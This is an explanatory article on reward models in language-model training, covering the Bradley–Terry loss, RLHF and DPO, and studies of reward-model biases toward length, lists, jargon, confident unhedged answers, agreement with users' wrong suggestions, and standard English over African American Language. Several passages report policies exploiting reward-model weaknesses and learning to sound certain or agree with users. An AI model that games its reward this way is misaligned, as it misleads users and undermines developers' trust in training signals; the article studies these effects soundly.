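# Reward models as stand-ins for human preference, and why they often favour the style of aligned AI models

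## What is a reward model, and how is it used to train a language model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores the response. Developers train it on records of which response people chose from two or more, so that its scores predict those choices. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model stands in for people because they could not read every response generated during this training.

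Several research groups have found that many reward models score AI assistants' writing above human writing on the same prompt, which has raised doubts about how well reward models stand in for human preference. Other reward models show no such gap. Training fits a reward model's scores only to the choices of paid annotators, which are not the same as ordinary readers' preferences.

### From a base model to preference data

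Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text, mostly from the internet. A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure at OpenAI that later work followed. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. They then trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The result already counts as an aligned model, meaning a language model trained further to behave as an assistant, whether by imitation, preference training or both.

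Imitation is limited in practice because somebody has to write the answers. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a main reason why the next step works so well. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had their models generate between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so researchers get a lot of data from each reading. These comparisons are called preference data. The annotator can also be another AI model, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how the latest models balance human and AI judgements.

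Many teams show annotators two responses at a time and ask them to rate the pair on a scale, such as from 1 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better). An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Lambert reports that Meta used the strength for Llama 2, requiring a wider margin between the two responses' scores when the preference was strong, but stopped for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. In either case, "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the alternative, so both may have been wrong or both excellent.

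### The Bradley–Terry model

To build the reward model itself, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which would output probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. They still need a rule that connects two such numbers to a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that a person chooses $y_1$ as

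$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of the following loss over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

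The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's score rises further above the chosen one's.

| Score difference | Predicted chance that people choose the higher-scored response | Loss if they do | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
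| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If 60 of 100 annotators choose the first response and 40 the second, a very large score difference in favour of the first gives almost no loss on the 60 choices but a large loss on each of the other 40. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing the first response equals the observed share of 0.6, which happens at a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

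A score difference therefore measures how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much better they think it is. If two responses differ only by a spelling mistake, 99 people in 100 may pick the correctly spelled one without caring much, and the ideal difference is 4.6. When readers split 60 to 40, the ideal difference is only 0.41, even if the choice matters a great deal to them.

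People don't always prefer the same response. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, the team split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the group left out with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the contractors' rate of agreement with one another, which suggests that the reward models had learned most of the preferences the contractors shared. They are weak evidence of what other people prefer, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

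### What the loss leaves open

Because the loss contains only differences, one can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing it:

$$\sigma\big((r(x,y_c) + k) - (r(x,y_r) + k)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The constant $k$ can be different for every prompt. Suppose two responses to a request for a poem score 3 and 2, and two responses to a question about tax score −4 and −5. In both cases, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. Adding 100 to both tax scores would fit the preference data equally well, so the data don't support the conclusion that the poem scoring 3 is a better response than the tax answer scoring −4. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They show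 that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same trained language model.

The level of a reward model's scores on each prompt is a by-product of the network and the training run. Developers sometimes choose the zero point by hand. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted all their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Anyone using the scores to compare human and AI writing therefore needs texts that answer the same prompt. Even then, the loss directly constrains only the scores of the kinds of text that annotators compared, which in Ouyang and colleagues' data were model outputs.

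### Training a language model against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step in which the reward model does its work. The language model in training, called the policy, generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation and about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels at all. The formal objective is

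$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model from which it started, usually the one that learned by imitation. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they part, and the number $\beta$ sets its price.

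Without the penalty, the policy could drift into producing kinds of text on which nobody has checked the reward model, and exploit the reward model's errors there. Continuing to train after higher scores stop meaning better responses is called overoptimisation. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

With the penalty in place, the objective has an exact solution:

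$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. That sum is infeasible to compute for real text, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate the ideal policy.

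An example with two possible responses shows how strongly $\beta$ matters. Suppose the starting model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and B's reward is one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy gives B about 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B more than 99.9% of the time, although the Bradley–Terry formula implies that about 27% of people would still choose A. If the penalty is weak, a modest majority preference can lead the model to give the preferred response almost every time.

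In the original experiment, contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the base model of the same size, GPT-3, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, had similar preferences. But they came from the same vendors, so the experiment did not show whether the wider public would agree.

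### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, just as the arbitrary constant did. This leaves the implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a text to the starting model's. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, B's probability rose from 10% to about 45% and A's fell from 90% to about 55%. Multiplying the difference between their log-ratios by $\beta$ gives 1, the original gap in score.

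Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference data. The identity also lets anyone with access to an aligned model and its base model compute the log-ratio for any text and treat it as a reward, even if the developers never published a reward model. On average, this reward favours the aligned model's responses over the base model's. It follows from the definition of the KL divergence that the average log-ratio is never negative over the aligned model's own responses and never positive over the base model's. These bounds don't determine how human writing will score.

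### Typicality and AUROC

Research on the preference for AI text also often refers to typicality and typicality bias. Typicality is how predictable a text is, measured by the log-likelihood that a base model gives it. For example, after the words "The cat sat on the", a base model might give "mat" a probability of 0.2 and "ottoman" a probability of 0.001. The natural logarithms are −1.6 and −6.9, so "mat" is more typical, though "ottoman" is equally good English and may be the true ending. The log-likelihood of a whole text is the sum of the logarithms for its words. Every added word lowers the sum, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length or an average per word. A typicality bias is a tendency to prefer the more typical of two equally good texts.

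AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the chance that a randomly drawn model-written text scores above a randomly drawn human one. If three model-written texts score 5, 3 and 2, and three human texts score 4, 1 and 0, the model-written text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. A value of 50% means neither kind of text tends to score higher, and a lower value means human texts do.

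AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare reward models with different scales, but it doesn't measure how wide the score gap is. If the two texts come from different prompts, the arbitrary constants add noise, which pushes AUROC towards 50% when both groups cover the same prompts.

### Where laboratories use reward models in 2026

Developers now use other training signals alongside learned scores. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics with a known solution or code with tests, they increasingly let the program give the reward. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), JetBrains's engineers describe a model whose reinforcement learning used only rewards of this kind. Every prompt in the data allowed an unambiguous check, and they saw no point in adding a learned reward whose noise might swamp the signal. Such a check determines whether an answer is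 right, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that it leaves open what else to reward, such as style or length.

No such check exists for conversation, so developers still use preference training there. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a main stage of training with checkable rewards, followed by software engineering and then a separate RLHF stage to improve the overall quality of interaction. Many developers have, however, moved from reward models that output only a number to generative reward models, which are language models specially trained to compare or grade responses in words before giving a verdict. A generative reward model closely resembles an LLM judge, which is a language model that is simply prompted to say which of two texts is better.

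*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies grew more capable, they exploited the weaknesses of reward models more often, especially those of smaller reward models. Judges that reason before they answer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so NVIDIA built a judge from the Ultra model itself. Lambert, however, writes that generative reward models tend to do worse than the older kind on the standard tests of reward models. Both observations can be true, because a test on a fixed set of responses does not involve a policy that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

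The new judges still learn from preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses RLHF data that include human preference judgements from the HelpSteer3 dataset and user votes from the public comparison site Arena. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains its generative reward model on pairs of responses, with a loss much like the Bradley–Terry one above.

DeepSeek went further and dropped scalar reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself grades responses using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) give the basic formula for the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. DeepSeek still needed some human annotation, though by its account only a small and varied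 set.

Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) combines three sources of reward. It describes rules as precise but narrow, outcome reward models (which score a finished response) as efficient and steady but easy to exploit, and generative reward models as harder to exploit but more erratic. The team also added responses by human experts as anchors for style, because it had observed that optimisation on model-generated text alone tends to converge on recognisably "model-like" writing, "often verbose, formulaic, or lacking the nuance of skilled human writing".

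## What do reward models learn from preference data?

Preference data record which response an annotator chose, but usually not whether they chose it for its correctness, clarity, tact or some other reason. Using any property that helps predict these choices lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so training gives that property weight in the score. This happens whether annotators wanted the property or it merely tended to accompany something they wanted.

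Suppose annotators care only about correctness, and the correct answer happens to be the longer one in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that can detect length but cannot check facts minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ above the shorter one. Its predictions are accurate on average for data like these. But when two answers are equally correct, the longer one still scores 0.85 higher, and a language model in training can gain this advantage by padding its responses. Real reward models detect many errors, so they rely less on length, but it still helps them predict which answer annotators prefer when the content is hard to judge.

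In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Given only the text, every model scored below 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best model reached 0.84 when the researchers added four measurements: the response's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt in meaning. These crude measurements therefore contained information about people's choices that the models had failed to extract from the text.

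### From a majority in the data to a fixed ranking

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced five features of responses from training data to finished reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. They examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

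To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses into pairs that differed mainly in that feature. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the choices implied by a strong reward model's scores.

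Disagreement between reward models and human judges differed greatly by feature, which the averages don't show. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred jargon and vagueness, and disagreed with the majority of the judges on more than half of those pairs. They disagreed on only about 15% of the formatting pairs, where the list version won 89.5% of the time across the models and people mostly chose it too. These rates are rough because there were only 100 pairs per feature, but the difference is too large to be chance.

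The rise from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the test is partly due to how scoring works. To best fit a 65.5% preference for lists, a reward model needs to add only about 0.64 to a list's score, but that is enough to rank the list version first whenever two responses are otherwise equal.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how formatting affects reward models' rankings. For each kind of formatting, they took 200 responses that contained it, removed it, and compared the scores of the two versions. A reward model unaffected by formatting would score the formatted version higher half the time.

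| Reward model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, which is FsfairX after further training against other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Implicit reward of the aligned model Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

The results differ widely between reward models, and some of the differences match the training data. In FsfairX's training data, emojis appeared in 0.49% of chosen responses and 0.61% of rejected ones, and FsfairX scored the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time. OffsetBias's developers trained it against several biases, but not formatting, and its preference for lists grew as a side effect.

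Zhang and colleagues also tested whether formatting in the training data causes a reward model to favour it. They started from about 72,000 comparisons, having deleted every example that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on this data favoured bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same text without it. Adding roughly 500 bold-text pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for bold text to 88%, and the same proportion of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. So few examples may have sufficed because formatting was the only difference between the two responses in each pair, and the filtered data contained no counterexamples.

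People who vote on Arena also choose formatted responses more often. Zhang and colleagues found lists in 39% of the winning responses they examined and 32% of the losing ones. The voters may have liked the lists, or the better models may have used more of them. A reward model trained on those votes would learn the same bonus for lists in either case.

### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

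Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the best response the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to a widely used accuracy test, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the six, each case has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

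A reward model can score highly on such a test and still make systematic errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models for such errors. Three come from Skywork and were trained with the same procedure, starting from different language models. One comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

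| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Picks right answer when it is concise | Picks right answer when it is verbose | Accuracy lost when right answer is hedged | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
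| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of the solution's length. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether it was given the original or the longer version of the correct solution.

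DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, but it picked the right answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was the longer one. The four newer reward models were biased towards shorter answers, and the accuracy of Allen AI's model fell by 25 points when the right answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Few readers would choose a wrong solution to avoid padding, though they might well dislike it.

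The penalty for verbose mathematics does not apply to every task. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they also reflect the arbitrary level of scores on each prompt. Longer responses may also often be better. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length ranged from −0.06 to +0.17 across the five models. Whether a current reward model favours or penalises length therefore depends on the task and on how one measures the effect.

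To test the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using questions from four datasets. They accept that a hedged right answer should score below a plain right one, but it should still score above a plain wrong one. When the models had to choose between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one, their accuracy was on average 22.6 percentage points lower than on pairs without hedges. On multiple-choice mathematics, the Skywork Llama model, the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

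In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, a wrong answer usually scored higher without a hedge than with one, even though a hedge should raise its score by warning the reader. The penalty for hedging depended little on whether the reward model could solve the problem. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model always scored the unhedged right answer above the hedged one, whether or not it could otherwise identify the right answer. A language model trained against such scores would learn to sound certain regardless of how likely its answers are to be right.

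The third test added a sentence to the prompt suggesting an answer from the user. The researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so that agreement with a wrong suggestion could not be an error the model would have made anyway. Agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 63%. When the suggestion was right, the newer models scored it highest between 84% and 99.6% of the time, and DeBERTa only 60% of the time. One would expect 100%, since the models got these questions right without the suggestion.

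Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy in the multiple-choice format depended on the position of the correct answer. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from under 1 point to almost 28, depending on the reward model and dataset. The effect was largest for DeBERTa and Skywork's smallest reward model.

### Removing a bias along one direction

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector $h$, a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts $h$ into a score. Some properties of text, such as length, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so longer responses lie further along the length direction. Fein and colleagues used such directions to correct finished reward models without retraining them.

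They first collected vectors for responses with the feature and for otherwise similar responses without it. For length, these were the verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems. They subtracted one group's average vector from the other's and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $v$. They then removed each new response's component along that direction before computing the score:

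$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

Removing the component along $v$ gives the same score to any two responses whose vectors differ only along $v$. For example, a reward model might have just two internal numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and compute its score as the first plus half the second. A long wrong answer with values (0, 5) then scores 2.5, while a short right answer with values (2, 0) scores 2. Setting the second number to zero changes the scores to 0 and 2, so the right answer scores higher.

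Real networks don't separate features this cleanly, but the method worked well for length. The Allen AI model's accuracy on verbose right answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about as good as guessing, which shows that its earlier accuracy had come from length. Correcting for hedging with a separate direction reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to about zero. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before either correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction.

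The correction also worked on a task closer to actual use, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses to a prompt. Removing the length direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. It did little to improve the answers picked on mathematics problems, where the share that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

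The same method worked less well for agreement with the user. After the researchers removed a direction for agreement from the Skywork Qwen 8B model, its agreement with wrong suggestions on one dataset fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had initially got wrong, its acceptance of a user's correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction represented agreement in general, whether the user was right or wrong.

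### Sensitivity to particular models' styles

Length and hedging are easy to name, but a reward model might also respond to the manner of a particular language model without any one feature standing out. Fein and colleagues built a measure of this from likelihoods. For a language model $m$, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, they computed the log-likelihood per byte of text:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

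Averaging over bytes instead of words allows comparison between language models that divide text into different units. A high value could mean that the response resembles what $m$ in particular would write, or only that it is predictable for any language model. To separate the two, the researchers subtracted the median value under a panel of the other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\; s_p(y \mid x).$$

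Suppose a 1,000-byte response has a log-likelihood of −200 under one model, or −0.20 per byte, and the median under the other models is −0.25 per byte. The difference is +0.05, so the response is more typical of that model than of the others. Subtracting the median removes the part of the score that comes from the text being easy for all the models to predict.

Finally, the researchers correlated this difference with the reward model's scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to 2,400 prompts. A positive correlation means that responses more typical of model $m$ tended to get higher scores.

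For each of the five reward models, the ten correlations had an average size between 0.08 and 0.12, and the largest had a size between 0.23 and 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Three of them, all from Skywork, gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models.

These effects are small. The square of a rank correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ranks that it accounts for, which is about 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 14% for the largest one, 0.37. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 means that the response more typical of the model gets the higher score in about 53% of randomly drawn pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. For 0.37, it is about 63%. Small effects can still matter in training, because they influence the policy's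 updates over many thousands of responses.

The correlations don't establish that the reward models were rewarding style itself. Text typical of a capable model may simply be better, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more capable than the Llama 2 models or the smallest Qwen models, whose typical text mostly scored lower. Reward models also didn't consistently favour the language model they were built from. The correlation for Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model with the Qwen3-8B language model was only 0.06. All the responses came from language models, so the experiment compared the styles of different models and did not test how reward models score human writing.

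Fein and colleagues argue that removing one direction cannot correct this sensitivity. They trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from the reward models' internal vectors, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured each classifier by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranked a text with the feature above one without it. For length, the AUROC fell from between 0.84 and 1.00 to between 0.51 and 0.77 after the removal, so a single direction had carried most of the information. For style, the first classifier's AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.85, which suggests that no single direction captures style well.

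A likely reason is that length is a single quantity that means the same thing for every prompt, while a model's style consists of many small choices that differ between a recipe and a computer program. Some of those choices also make a response better, so removing them would discard information about quality. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the paper does not report removing a style direction and measuring the effect on scores. A second classifier could detect little style after the first direction was removed (0.53 to 0.62), so any remaining style information was either weak or in a form that linear methods cannot detect.

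### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which comparisons a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it gets right only after training on them. They trained the same small reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. They measured memorisation as the average probability the model gave the correct choice when it had trained on the comparison, minus the average when it had not. If those averages are 95% and 55%, the measure is 0.40.

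The team applied this to two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons of responses from 21 language models. Community has 137,000 comparisons, and all four responses in each turn come from the same model. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict the results from 84 properties of the responses, along with records of who wrote and judged them, and estimated how much each property contributed.

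In PRISM, the strongest determinant of the reward model's scores was which language model had written the response. The reward model never saw the names, so it must have inferred the source from the text. It gave higher scores to the writing of certain models even in comparisons outside its training data. It did badly on comparisons where a usually favoured model lost, and learned many of them only as exceptions. This shortcut is partly justified, because people also tended to prefer the favoured models and a better model usually gives a better answer, but it fails when the weaker model gives the better answer. This is stronger evidence than the small correlations above that reward models can respond to an author's style, although here too all the responses compared came from language models.

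The reward model also correctly predicted unseen comparisons in which the chosen response was longer or more complex, but had to memorise those in which it was not. In PRISM, the comparisons that needed the most memorising typically had brief chosen responses, some only one word long. Similarly, the reward model generalised well to cases where people chose the response that complied with the user's request, but had to memorise cases where they chose a refusal.

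Verhoeven and colleagues found the most memorisation where users had expressed the strongest preference. A well-designed learner would do the reverse, memorising the subtle or contested comparisons and handling the obvious ones by general rules. The Bradley–Terry loss may explain this, because widening the score difference keeps reducing the loss on clear-cut comparisons but can raise it on contested ones. In PRISM, the training objective also used the strength of each preference directly, which may have added to the effect, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not use preference strength.

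Another strong predictor in Community was users' education, but this was an accident of recruitment. The reward model did worse on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Their English and topics did not differ from those of other users. All of these results are associations, since the researchers did not alter the features and retrain the model. They come mainly from a one-billion-parameter reward model, although a reduced run with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

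### Dialect

Gaps in preference data can also bias a reward model. African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, is scarce in the datasets used to train reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 comparisons from the original RewardBench, mostly in standard American English, and translated the prompts and responses into African American Language using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

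Every reward model was less accurate on texts translated into African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The translated responses also scored 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the originals, a moderate to large difference. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to responses in standard English, so training a language model with them would push it away from the user's dialect.

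The researchers also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly Twitter posts and their human translations into standard English, and the results were less uniform. Six reward models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot responses, so they are a poor test of normal use. But some of the penalty for the rule-based translations may be for unnatural text rather than for the dialect. Student judges who spoke the dialect had earlier rated the naturalness of text produced by the rules that alter spelling to reflect pronunciation at about 3 out of 5.

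Newer evidence also suggests that the bias varies with context. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that reward models scored words exclusive to the dialect higher in isolation than words exclusive to standard English, but penalised whole reasoning texts in the dialect by amounts that depended on the task and the reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven older reward models with answers to opinion surveys and found that they consistently matched some demographic groups better than others.

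### Do common words score higher?

If reward models inherit tendencies from the language models they are built from, their scores might favour common words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this by scoring every possible one-token reply to a prompt. A token is a word or word fragment from a language model's vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and they ran it through ten open reward models.

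The rankings differed even between reward models from the same developer. One ranked variants of "love" near the top, while another ranked "freedom" first. Reward models can also learn unwanted correlations. One model ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom, among fragments of computer code, and another ranked "blacks" very low. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because names of minority groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the reward model learned to penalise the names themselves.

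Common words scored higher. The researchers tested how a word's score related to its frequency in English for three versions of the prompt, which asked for the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing ever. Pleasant words tend to be more common than unpleasant ones, which could explain a positive result for "greatest" and "best", so the researchers repeated the analysis with each word's emotional value held constant.

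| Prompt asks for | Reward models that significantly favoured common words | The same, with emotional value held constant |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Much of the apparent preference for common words on the two positive prompts came from the pleasantness of those words. The preference remained on the negative prompt, where pleasantness could not explain it. The evidence therefore supports a word-frequency effect in many reward models, but the effect depends on the prompt.

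Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the base model, which learned during training which words are common. Their other results fit this, since reward models built from the same language model ranked words slightly more alike than their benchmark results alone would predict. Annotators' preference for familiar text could also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. It also measured something narrower than typicality, since a common English word can still be an unlikely reply to a particular prompt, and people rarely want one-word answers from a chatbot.

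## Do reward models score AI text above human writing?

Many reward models score text by aligned models above human writing, but the gap varies widely and some reward models show none. The gap is widest for stories by amateur writers and smaller for news and academic writing. Some reward models score human writing higher on certain kinds of text. Most of the evidence comes from research meant to detect AI text, not to measure preference, which affects how the figures can be interpreted.

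### The original finding

The finding goes back to *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024). Developers train language models to produce responses that reward models score highly, so the researchers suspected that the score might identify AI text. They tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa with only 435 million parameters, without further training. It scored 150 human stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to prompts, and 150 stories by GPT-4. The AUROC was 92.8%, so a randomly drawn GPT-4 story outscored a randomly drawn human one about 93% of the time. With samples of this size, chance variation is about 3 points either way.

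The gap was narrower for other kinds of writing. The AUROC was 92.8% for stories but averaged 79.0% across stories, news articles and answers to biomedical questions, so the news articles and biomedical answers must have averaged about 72%. The gap also depended on which model wrote the text. The three-domain average was 80.9% for Llama 3 70B and 64.1% for Google's Gemini Pro.

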